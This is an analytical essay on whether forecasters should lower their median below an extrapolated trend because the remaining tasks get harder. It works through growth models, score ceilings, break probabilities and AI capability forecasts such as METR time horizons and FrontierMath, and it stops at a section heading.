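# Setting a median forecast below the trend because tasks get harder: the reasoning and its track record

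## What it means to set a median below a trend

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by measuring how fast it has changed in the past and continuing that rate to a future date. People have used it for the price of solar panels, life expectancy, national income and, lately, the abilities of AI systems. Many forecasters then choose a value a little below the trend because the remaining tasks look harder than those already done. Theory and the record of past forecasts can both help settle whether this adjustment improves a forecast.

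In a hypothetical example, a quantity is 10 today and has doubled every year. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 80 in three years. A forecaster thinks the remaining tasks will be harder, so she sets her median forecast at 64, the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The difference between 80 and 64 is her allowance for difficulty.

This series curves upward on an ordinary graph but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the natural unit of distance is the doubling. The trend climbs three doublings in three years, from 10 to 80. Her 64 is about 2.68 doublings above 10, so the allowance is 0.32 of a doubling. She could also describe it as 20 percent off the final value, growth of 86 percent a year instead of 100, or a delay of about four months, and her choice can make the allowance sound large or small.

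### Which trend, and how far off it might be

The invented series has a known rate, but for a real series the forecaster has to estimate the rate from a fitting window, the stretch of past data she chooses to use. The estimate can depend heavily on that choice. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), a review of evidence on forecasting methods, cites a fertility model that predicted a rise when fitted to five years of data and a fall when fitted to thirty.

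A more recent case comes from AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The measure is rough. METR (2026), the research organisation that publishes it, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

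Calling a forecast "below the trend" means little unless the forecaster names the period used to measure the trend. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, had put her median for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours. She revisited the arithmetic in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Starting from five hours, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 leads to about 16 hours, the faster doubling time since 2024 to about 43, and the pace of 2025 alone to 54. Her median was therefore half a doubling above the first trend and more than a doubling below the last.

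Cotra concluded that she would probably have done better using only the latest year. Armstrong and colleagues recommend the longest series of valid and relevant data, because a forecaster who can choose the starting point can influence the result. The two approaches give different results when a trend has changed speed, and the difference can be large. In Cotra's example, the results from the shortest and longest windows differ by 1.7 doublings, about five times the allowance in the invented series.

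Even a well-chosen trend will miss. The spread is the standard deviation of the forecast error at a given distance ahead, measured in doublings for an exponential trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how it grows for the costs of technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose the yearly shocks have an estimated standard deviation K, the forecaster has fitted the rate to the last m yearly changes, and she is looking τ years ahead. The square of the spread is then

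K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

In the last bracket, the τ term comes from the accumulating shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated rate. The middle factor matters only when the window is short. If the shocks in the invented series have a standard deviation of half a doubling a year, the spread at three years is just under one doubling when the forecaster has twenty yearly changes to work from, and about one and a half doublings with only five.

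One doubling is a convenient assumption for the standard deviation. On a bell curve measured in doublings and centered on 80, it gives roughly a two-in-three chance that the outcome lands between 40 and 160, a range much wider than the gap between 80 and 64.

### Three changes that people confuse

A forecaster who worries that progress will disappoint can change her forecast in several ways. She can allow for difficulty by moving the whole distribution down, so that its median falls from the trend value of 80 to 64. The other changes leave the median at 80. She can stretch only the lower tail if she thinks progress is equally likely to land above or below the trend but that any shortfall will be large, or widen both tails if she trusts the trend less in either direction. The figures below start from a spread of one doubling and double it on whichever side she stretches.

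| Forecast for year three | Median | One chance in six of less than | One chance in six of more than | Chance of more than 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the trend | 80 | 40 | 160 | 50% |
| Median moved down | 64 | 32 | 128 | 37% |
| Lower tail stretched | 80 | 20 | 160 | 50% |
| Both tails widened | 80 | 20 | 320 | 50% |

"The remaining tasks are harder" might support any of the last three rows, depending on what the speaker means. If she means that progress will probably fall short of the trend, she has to set her median below it. If she means that progress may stall at some point she can't predict, a longer lower tail represents her view more accurately.

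The phrase "central forecast" adds to the confusion because some forecasters use it for the median and others for the mode, the single most likely value. In the 1990s, the Bank of England used it for the mode. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) describes how the Bank built its published inflation forecast from separate judgements about the central path, the degree of uncertainty and the balance of risks. In 1997, for instance, members of several building societies received windfalls when the societies became banks. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought a surprise was much more likely to be on the high side. It kept the central view and skewed the distribution upward.

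When a forecaster keeps the mode fixed and adds risk on one side, the median shifts towards that side. In the invented series, suppose she keeps 80 as the most likely value on the logarithmic scale and uses the same two-piece bell curve as the Bank, with a spread of one doubling above the mode and one and a half below it. Her median is then about 64. The first forecaster reached the same number, but this one reached it by allowing for setbacks, and she may well believe that ordinary progress will keep to the trend.

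On an exponential trend, widening both tails of a forecast raises its mean, because a very high outcome adds more to the mean than a very low one takes away. If the median stays at 80, the mean rises from about 102 with a spread of one doubling to about 209 with a spread of two. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median partly because they could do so without first estimating the variance.

### The argument and the reply

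The case for the allowance is that people solve the easier problems in a field first, and the remaining ones take more people, money and computing power for the same gain. A rate measured while the problems are easy will therefore overstate later progress. In the invented series, the step from 40 to 80 should require more resources than the step from 10 to 20, and on a fixed budget it should take longer.

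Some forecasters build this reasoning into a model. The AI Futures Project published one with a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. A commenter writing to the forum author titotal called that setting crucial. More often, forecasters make the argument informally, as did the survey respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* who cited a benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its trend.

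The reply is that tasks were also getting harder during the past doublings. The step from 5 to 10 was once the hard one, and before it the step from 2.5 to 5. Each time, the easiest tasks had already been done, and the series still doubled on schedule because research inputs grew, tools improved, or earlier results made later ones easier to get. The measured rate therefore already reflects rising difficulty, and lowering the forecast for it again would count it twice.

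If the reply is right, rising task difficulty alone is not a reason to set a median below the trend. The forecaster also needs to believe that difficulty is about to rise faster than it used to, or that whatever has been offsetting it is about to weaken. Forecasters can use a growth model to estimate when either change would slow the trend, and by how much.

*Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) addressed a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Its procedure has analysts classify a series by the combined direction of all the forces acting on it. Those forces might push the series up or down regardless of its recent course (growth or decay), support its current trend, oppose that trend, or pull the series back towards a mean. When a series is already rising and has growth forces behind it, the procedure extends the trend without adjustment. Rising difficulty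 is one of the forces being combined, and it is present in nearly every field, so its presence doesn't show that the combined force has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues came to a similar view after a mistake they acknowledge. They began with the rule that an uncertain forecaster should predict less change, but dropped it because the accumulated evidence sometimes supports a larger change. They still favour reducing the trend in many situations. Damped trends, whose slope shrinks by a fixed proportion with each step ahead, have had a following among statisticians since Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested a version in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. But Armstrong and colleagues give Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years, as an example of a trend that forecasters should not reduce. It had held for more than half a century, even though chip engineers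 could have said at almost any point that the next step looked harder than the last. In 2015, Armstrong and colleagues thought that forecasting a slowdown without strong evidence of a changed cause would be the less conservative choice. Fildes and Petropoulos (2014), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, a commentary on Armstrong and colleagues' review, accepted its main ideas but objected to applying "be conservative" automatically.

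### Other reasons to forecast below a trend

A forecaster can have good reasons for choosing 64 that have nothing to do with harder tasks. One is regression to the mean. A series that has just had an exceptionally good run will probably slow down, because some of the run was luck. After an unusually poor run, the same correction would put the forecast above the recent trend, whereas an allowance for harder tasks can only lower the forecast.

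A ceiling on scores is another reason to forecast below a trend. No one can score more than 100 percent on a test, so a steadily climbing score must flatten near the top even if the last questions are no harder than the rest. In her January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected about 80 percent on a set of difficult mathematics problems where a broader index of AI progress implied 85, because she thought gains would slow as scores neared the maximum. The underlying ability could have stayed on trend even if gains in the score slowed.

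Slower growth in spending on computing power could also justify a median below the trend. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon, assuming AI does not start to accelerate its own progress through software alone. The same cut from today would leave the invented series at 28 in three years instead of 64, even with tasks no harder than the trend already assumed. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* also forecast that the recent fast pace would ease once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

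Caution about overclaiming is a different kind of reason to forecast below the trend, because it concerns the forecaster's reputation rather than the quantity being forecast. Someone who would rather be wrong on the low side may say 64 while privately thinking the result is equally likely to be above or below 80, in which case 64 is not their median. *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official forecasts for the British public finances, answers no. The office is legally required to judge whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting its fiscal targets, and it could not do that with a deliberately cautious forecast.

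These distinctions matter once results come in. If the invented series ends at 64 because its funders cut the budget, the forecaster's number was right, but her argument about difficulty may still have been wrong. The reasons a forecaster gave at the time are therefore useful evidence, along with the size of the miss. Statisticians have run hindcasts (forecasts made with only the data available at some past date) on large collections of series, with and without a reduced slope. Psychologists have studied how people extend a line on a graph and how they adjust one that a computer has drawn. Official bodies and expert panels have left long records of forecasts for life expectancy, solar power and national growth, and since 2021 AI forecasters have made numerical forecasts that others could check within a year or two.

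## When rising difficulty slows a trend, and when it does not

Economists have a model in which problems keep getting harder and progress still keeps its pace. It revises an earlier model from 1990, in which Paul Romer assumed that each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of ideas, so twice as many researchers would mean twice the growth rate. But the American economy has grown by about two percent a year for two centuries while research spending rose a great deal, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recount in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. In 1995 Charles Jones changed one term in Romer's equation so that a larger stock of ideas makes the next one harder to find.

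In Jones's version, the growth rate of a technology is

g = δ × S^λ × A^(−β).

S stands for research inputs, meaning the people, money and computing power spent on making progress, and A stands for the level the technology has reached. The constant δ covers everything else that makes a field more or less productive. The exponent λ measures how much extra inputs help. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, the growth rate rises by less, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast difficulty rises as A increases. If β is 0.5 and inputs stay fixed, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 percent.

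Inputs rarely stay fixed, so let them grow at a rate n. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating shows that g itself then changes at a proportional rate of λn − βg. Growing inputs push g up through the first term, and the rising level pulls it down through the second. When g is high the pull wins and growth slows, and when g is low growth speeds up. The two terms cancel at

g = λn/β,

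and growth stays there for as long as inputs keep growing at n.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and inputs grow by 20 percent a year, with all rates compounding continuously. The steady growth rate is then 40 percent a year, so the level doubles every 21 months. Each doubling needs 41 percent more inputs than the one before, and inputs grow by 41 percent in that time. The series therefore stays a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though the work gets harder without limit.

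The invented series from the previous section fits the same pattern. With these exponents, the step from 40 to 80 needs twice the research inputs of the step from 10 to 20. The series reaches 80 on time because inputs have doubled by then.

The formula also shows exactly how double counting occurs. A forecaster who fits a trend measures λn/β, which already includes the effect of rising difficulty through β. If she then lowers her forecast for difficulty, she counts that effect twice. A forecast below the trend requires a change in n, λ or β after the fitting window, or a fall in the field's general productivity δ.

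### Eighteen times as many researchers

Computer chips are the best-known measured case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers when they wrote as in the early 1970s. At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, four decades contain about twenty doublings, so each took roughly 16 percent more researchers than the last. In Jones's equation, that puts β at about a fifth of λ. Bloom and colleagues also found rising effort and falling output per researcher in a range of other industries, products and firms.

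Someone who lowered her forecast of chip density in 1975 because of rising difficulty would have been right about the difficulty but made her forecast less accurate. If the industry had kept its workforce at its early-1970s size, one of the recent doublings would have taken about 36 years instead of two, assuming λ is 1. Chip companies instead hired more people, and she mainly needed to forecast that hiring.

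Hiring can't continue at that rate forever, though. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people do research, and that share has an upper limit. In models of this kind, long-run improvement in living standards depends on population growth alone. If the population grows by one percent a year and the exponents are those in the example, growth in the technology eventually settles at two percent a year. A forecaster can usually ignore this limit when looking three years ahead, but not fifty, unless she expects machines to work as researchers.

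Economists disagree about whether ideas have become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues inferred that they have from the gap between research effort and growth. Fort and colleagues object that this combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They built a record of American firms' patents from 1977 to 2021 and examined each step separately. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm raised its research spending by one percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either, and the decline in growth was in the part that patents didn't explain.

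Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth might be ones that nobody patents. Their estimates also aren't causal. Among publicly traded companies alone, patents per research dollar fell, as earlier economists had noticed, but measures that adjust for patent quality rose even for those companies.

I would expect this dispute to matter less for the forecast than for the story behind it.

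Both sides accept that research inputs grew much faster than the output they were meant to raise, and a forecaster needs that ratio to judge how a change in inputs would affect the trend. But if regulation or market structure absorbed the extra effort, harder tasks are the wrong explanation, and the drag could ease or worsen with no change in the tasks. Fort and colleagues point out that economists can always make Jones's equation match the data by choosing a different β for each period or industry. A β chosen that way describes the past but gives little independent evidence that rising difficulty will soon slow the trend.

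### When inputs slow down

Suppose that funders halve the growth of inputs in the example, from 20 to 10 percent a year. The steady growth rate falls from 40 percent to 20, but growth doesn't drop there at once, because inputs are still as large as they were the day before and are still rising. If g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of the change and n is the new growth rate of inputs, then after t years

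1/g = β/(λn) + (1/g₀ − β/(λn)) × e^(−λnt).

| Years after the change | Growth rate | Shortfall from the old trend | Shortfall in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 32% | 13% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 25% | 64% | 1.47 |

After three years, growth has fallen to about 32 percent, and the level is about 13 percent below the old trend. A forecaster who halved the growth rate on the first day would have predicted a level 45 percent below the trend, more than three times the shortfall. Even with inputs completely frozen, the level would be only 23 percent below the trend after three years.

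The delay is shorter when inputs grow faster. Near the steady rate, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of λn a year, so if inputs grow 10 percent a year, half the gap closes in about seven years. For AI, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts this half-life at months, because computing power has been growing so quickly, and ignores the transition.

In that paper's model, companies use computing power to train AI systems, which raises the time horizon directly, and to run experiments, which raises it indirectly by improving the training algorithms. Algorithmic progress follows Jones's equation, with experimental computing as the only research input, so algorithms improve at a constant λ/β times the growth rate of that computing. Adding the two effects makes horizon growth proportional to computing growth.

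The paper derives dates from OpenAI's projections of its computing spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In the paper's forecast, computing grows at about its past pace until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the simple trend gives. At 80 percent reliability, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend predicts. This delay is longer because the 80 percent milestone comes later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown.

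Those dates depend much more on some assumptions than on others. When the model includes human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Allowing for diminishing returns to computing lengthens the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The evidence for constant returns comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales fits them well, with some levelling off at the top, and the paper doesn't treat the result as decisive. The model also starts from the seven-month doubling time since 2019, which is slower than the pace since 2024, so the length of the delay is more informative than the calendar dates.

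Rising difficulty matters in the model because it makes progress depend on growing inputs, and the forecast falls when those inputs grow more slowly. Tasks get harder at the same rate before and after the slowdown, so the lower forecast is not an allowance for difficulty in the usual sense.

### Scores with a ceiling

Item-response models show how much a benchmark score flattens near its ceiling while ability stays on trend. Psychologists who design exams use them to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest of these,

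chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

An AI system whose ability equals the difficulty of the tasks gets half of them right. If its successors gain one unit of ability a year, the score goes from 50 percent to 73, then 88, then 95. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 15 to 7, although ability keeps rising at the same rate. A forecaster who extends the first year's gain in a straight line will predict 96 percent for the second year and an impossible 119 for the third. She needs to set her forecast below the trend if she extrapolates the score, but not if she extrapolates ability and then converts it into a score.

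Forecasters can take the second course by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory to place AI systems and benchmarks on one scale, even when the systems have taken different tests. Epoch AI says a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, whereas the index can continue as harder tests replace easier ones. It finds that the highest index value has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

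Index points are hard to interpret on their own, so Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any index value. Each curve is the S-shaped logistic function in the formula above, fitted to the scores of real systems. The steeper the curve, the more quickly systems will exhaust the benchmark, and the narrower the range of index values over which it can tell them apart.

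Cotra relied on this conversion to forecast a score of about 80 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's four-tier set of difficult mathematics problems. The index implied 85 percent. When she made the forecast on Planned Obsolescence, the top index value was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median of 169 for the end of 2026 was on the trend. She lowered only the score, to allow for slower gains near the maximum.

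But the conversion from index to score had already flattened the score near the top. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at an index of about 142, with 19 percent on an earlier version of FrontierMath. On a rough logistic curve through that point and Cotra's 85 percent at 169, the score rises about 36 percentage points over the 15 index points before 169, but only 12 over the next 15. Lowering the score from 85 to 80 percent on this curve is equivalent to lowering the index by about three points, or a little over two months of progress. Cotra did not assume slower progress when she forecast the index itself.

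There were better arguments for 80 than the one Cotra gave. In January no system had come near 169, so the upper part of the curve was extrapolated from weaker systems, and forecasters have trouble locating the top of an S-curve before the data reach it. Faulty problems were also a sound reason to forecast below the curve, because they could have put the real ceiling below 100. If one answer key in ten is wrong, a perfect solver scores about 90, and a curve that runs up to 100 will overshoot. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five.

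In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. With half the year left, the score had already passed both her adjusted forecast of 80 and the unadjusted 85, so the adjustment made her forecast less accurate. One result can't show that double counting was to blame, since the unadjusted figure was also too low. Epoch AI's corrections to the answer key also complicate the comparison, because they give a strong system marks for correct answers that the old key had rejected.

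By contrast, Cotra left her forecast for Tier 4, the hardest tier, at whatever the index implied. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on it in early 2026. Fable 5 scored 88 percent, a point higher than on the easier tiers, and OpenAI later claimed 98 percent in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. The Tier 4 problems had also changed in the meantime, with 12 corrected and seven removed. Still, a forecaster who had looked at the problems and expected a long delay between the third tier and the fourth would have been badly wrong. The tiers rank problems by how hard they are for mathematicians, and the order may be different for AI systems.

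### Reasons a trend might speed up

The factors that keep a trend steady can also change in ways that speed it up. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced step-by-step reasoning, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use it. A forecaster who had measured only the older kind of model would have needed to raise her estimate of the trend.

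In her later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra bases an argument about time horizons on how easily tasks of different lengths can be divided. Most one-hour tasks, such as finding the cause of one failed software test, are hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. Month-long projects are easier to divide, and projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller pieces. Her colleague Tom Cunningham gives the extreme example of counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina*. One reader might need ten hours, but 300 readers with a page each could finish in a minute.

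METR chooses tasks that are hard to split up, so for tasks of up to about 20 hours, one person and a large team have needed similar amounts of time. For longer tasks, the two times may differ. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and divide up a much longer project. Their time horizon, which METR measures in the hours one person would need, could then grow faster than exponentially, even if the difficulty of the separate pieces rose no faster than before. The time horizon would then exaggerate gains in ability, whereas a benchmark score near 100 percent understates them.

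Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into tickets will fully work. People on such a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that a list of tickets doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than a human team would.

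The second argument is that AI systems will speed up the research that improves them. Jones's equation can accommodate this if effective inputs grow with the technology as well as with the budget. Write them as S × A^φ, where φ measures how much each improvement in the technology helps researchers make the next one. The steady growth rate becomes

g = λn/(β − λφ).

With the exponents from the example, a φ of 0.1 raises steady growth from 40 to 50 percent a year. More help raises the steady rate further as φ approaches 0.5, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. Once φ reaches 0.5, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

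Nobody has a good measurement of φ, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI describes humans as still central to the work. These are a company's estimates of its own product, and a success rate on separate tasks doesn't translate directly into a faster pace of research. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, agents that write code more quickly will add little.

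*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adopts an extreme form of that last view, assuming that compute is the only input to algorithmic research. This excludes a feedback loop in which AI labour speeds up AI research, so the projected delays hold only until such a loop begins, if one does.

A forecaster can also double count the help programmers get from AI tools. Programmers were already using these tools during the past two years, so the trend for those years includes whatever the tools contributed. She has to expect that help to become more important before she raises her median above the trend, just as she has to expect difficulty to rise faster before she lowers it.

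### What would justify the lower number

The evidence needed to justify a forecast below the trend depends on what is expected to slow it. Slower growth in research inputs is the easiest cause to look for, because companies and governments often announce budgets and building plans years ahead. A ceiling on the measure can justify a lower forecast only if the forecaster's method doesn't already account for it. A forecaster who extends a trend in raw scores should allow for slower gains near 100 percent. Converting from an ability index already builds in that slowdown, so any further reduction needs evidence about the test itself, such as an audit that finds wrong answer keys.

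A faster rise in difficulty is harder to establish, and an impression that the remaining tasks are hard is not enough. A record of how much research each recent doubling took would be better evidence. If the research needed had been growing by 16 percent per doubling, as the figures for chips imply, and then began growing by 30 percent, the forecaster would have a reason to expect slower progress unless inputs also grew fast enough to compensate.

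In the invented series, the forecaster's choice of 64 instead of 80 implies a sizeable change of this kind. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, inputs have to grow by 41 percent a year for the series to keep doubling annually. For the series to end at 64 after three years, input growth would have to fall immediately to about 27 percent a year. If input growth stayed at 41 percent, β would have to jump from 0.5 to about 0.66, so that difficulty rose a third faster than it did over the period she used to fit the trend.

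## How far the median should move

The forecaster who chose 64 over 80 probably expects the series to keep to its trend but sees some chance of a serious slowdown, for one of the reasons in the previous section. She can turn that chance into a median with a little algebra. The calculations below are illustrations using the invented series, not estimates for any real trend.

Let p be the chance that the trend slows so much that the outcome lands below her new median. Otherwise, the outcome follows the trend, with an error that forms a bell curve when she measures it in doublings. Half of all the probability has to lie below the median. The slow case supplies p of that half, so the on-trend case has to supply the other 0.5 − p out of its total of 1 − p. The median therefore sits where the on-trend curve, taken alone, has a cumulative probability of

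(0.5 − p)/(1 − p).

If p is 20 percent, this comes to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. A bell curve has 37.5 percent of its probability below a point 0.32 standard deviations under its centre. If the standard deviation is one doubling, the median falls by 0.32 doublings, from 80 to about 64. A 20 percent chance of a serious slowdown would therefore justify her allowance, provided she sees no chance of a speed-up.

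If she does see one, let q be the chance that the trend speeds up so much that the outcome lands above the median. The on-trend case now has a total of only 1 − p − q, and the formula becomes

(0.5 − p)/(1 − p − q).

| Chance of a slowdown (p) | Shift with no speed-up, in spreads | Median with no speed-up | Median with a 10% chance of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 73 | 80 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 64 | 71 |
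| 30% | 0.57 | 54 | 59 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 41 | 45 |

When p and q are equal, the formula gives one half and the median stays on the trend, whatever their size. A forecaster who argues for a lower median has to believe that a slowdown is more likely than a speed-up, and by a fair margin if the median is to move more than trivially. The formula stops working when p is 50 percent or more, because the median falls inside the slow case and the forecaster needs a forecast of the slowdown itself.

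The shift also depends on the spread. With only five yearly changes, the invented series had a spread of about one and a half doublings, and the same 20 percent chance would lower the median to 57. With a spread of half a doubling, the median would be 72. A vaguer forecast moves further because its curve is wider and flatter, so the forecaster has to lower the median more to cover the same amount of probability.

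In 1964 Peter Huber worked out how far the median of a sample can go wrong when some share of the data is bad. His answer is the formula above with the sign reversed. *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1991) gives a derivation. The error is largest when all the bad data lie far out on one side, so a 20 percent chance of a slowdown can move the forecaster's median by at most 0.32 spreads, however severe the slowdown. A sensitivity result in Loh's lecture slides, *Robust statistics* (2023), also yields a rule of thumb for small chances, which is that the shift is about 1.25 spreads times p. This is close to the exact answer at 10 percent but about a fifth too low at 20 percent.

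### Mild slowdowns and late ones

The formula assumes that every outcome in the slow case falls below the median, but most slowdowns that people worry about would leave some above it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that growth drops at once to two-thirds of its old rate. The slow case is then centred on 40 and has its own spread of one doubling, so some of its outcomes land above 64. Less than the full 20 percent therefore falls below the median, which moves only to 70. If growth instead drops to a third of its old rate, the median is 65, and if growth stops altogether, the median is 64. Once a slowdown is severe enough to put nearly all its outcomes below the median, a more severe one barely lowers the median further.

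The timing of a break matters more. The shortfall, in doublings, is the cut in the growth rate multiplied by the time left. A complete stop after one year leaves the series at 20, while a stop after two and a half years leaves it at 57, only half a doubling below the trend and well within ordinary error. If the break comes from a cut in research inputs, growth declines gradually, so a late cut matters even less.

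A 20 percent chance of a break in the next three years doesn't justify a median of 64. If the break is equally likely to come at any time in that period, the median is 69 if it stops growth completely and 73 if it halves growth. To get down to 64, the forecaster would need a 29 percent chance of a complete stop or a 45 percent chance of a halving, and both are high for a trend that is still on course.

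### Where the chance of a slowdown comes from

A forecaster needs the chance that the trend will end within three years, and she can't get it from the fact that every exponential ends eventually. The simplest model assumes the same chance of a break each year. A yearly chance of about 7 percent, for example, adds up to 20 percent over three years. But she rarely knows the yearly chance, and a run without a break is evidence that it is low.

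The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that uses only the length of the run. Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. She is then equally likely to be at any point between its start and its end. If she has seen it for t years, the chance that it ends within T more is

T/(t + T).

A trend that has lasted 12 years has a 20 percent chance of ending within three more years and a 50 percent chance of ending within another 12. If it has lasted 27 years, its chance of ending within three more falls to 10 percent.

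*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reaches nearly the same answer without the assumption about a random moment, which strikes many people as a trick. It starts from a method that Pierre-Simon Laplace used for drawing balls from an urn. Each draw has the same unknown chance of ending a run of white balls, and Laplace treated every value of that chance from zero to one as equally likely at the outset. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next draw ends the run is 1/(n + 2). For a trend with 12 unbroken years, the same reasoning gives a 19 percent chance of a break in the next three, compared with Gott's 20 percent. The yearly chance of a break stays fixed in this model, but a longer run is evidence that it was low from the start.

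Ord works out what happens if the risk of a break rises with time, which is roughly what someone who worries about harder tasks has in mind. If the yearly risk grows in proportion to the trend's age, from an unknown starting scale, then in the long run the chance of surviving T more years is the square of t/(t + T). A trend that has lasted twelve years then has a 36 percent chance of breaking within the next three, so this version of the worry does raise p considerably. Older trends are still safer than young ones, though, because survival is evidence that the risk started out small.

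The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule doesn't hold in general. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), he agrees that half of all the things in progress at a given moment are in the first half of their lives. But once you know how old a particular thing is, its chance of doubling its age needn't be even, because it depends on what you already believed about how long such things last. Gott's rule follows only if you can identify no natural time scale. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

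Gott answers, in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), that the rule applies to a random dog and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He also reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day in 1993 when he published the rule. The rule gave each leader a 95 percent range for their remaining time in office, and 295 of the 312 settled cases fell inside. But each range ran from 1/39 of the time already served to 39 times it. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, that meant three days to more than 13 years. A success rate on ranges that wide is weak support for a claim that p is 20 percent rather than 10. Gott accepts that records of how long similar things lasted may give better predictions. The constitution and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed Clinton's range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and he left office 2,795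 days later.

I think Caves is right about most trends that people forecast. Funding plans and physical limits have time scales, and a forecaster who knows them should use them first. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on AI forecasting, agrees and reserves the rule for people who claim no knowledge of what drives a trend. It dates the current era of AI progress to 2019 and gets a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two more years.

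That figure depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Counting from 2017, when dramatic progress had already begun according to the essay, the chance is 18 percent. Counting from 2024, when Epoch AI's capability index sped up, the trend is two years old and the rule gives 50 percent. The forecaster faced the same choice when she picked a fitting window, and she should at least be consistent.

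A bigger problem with using 22 percent as p is that Gott's rule gives the chance that a trend ends, and a trend can end by speeding up, as the capability index did. The 22 percent therefore has to cover both p and q. If she splits it evenly, the median doesn't move. To move it, she needs a reason to think a slowdown is more likely than a speed-up, and the age of the trend doesn't give her one.

### Counting past breaks

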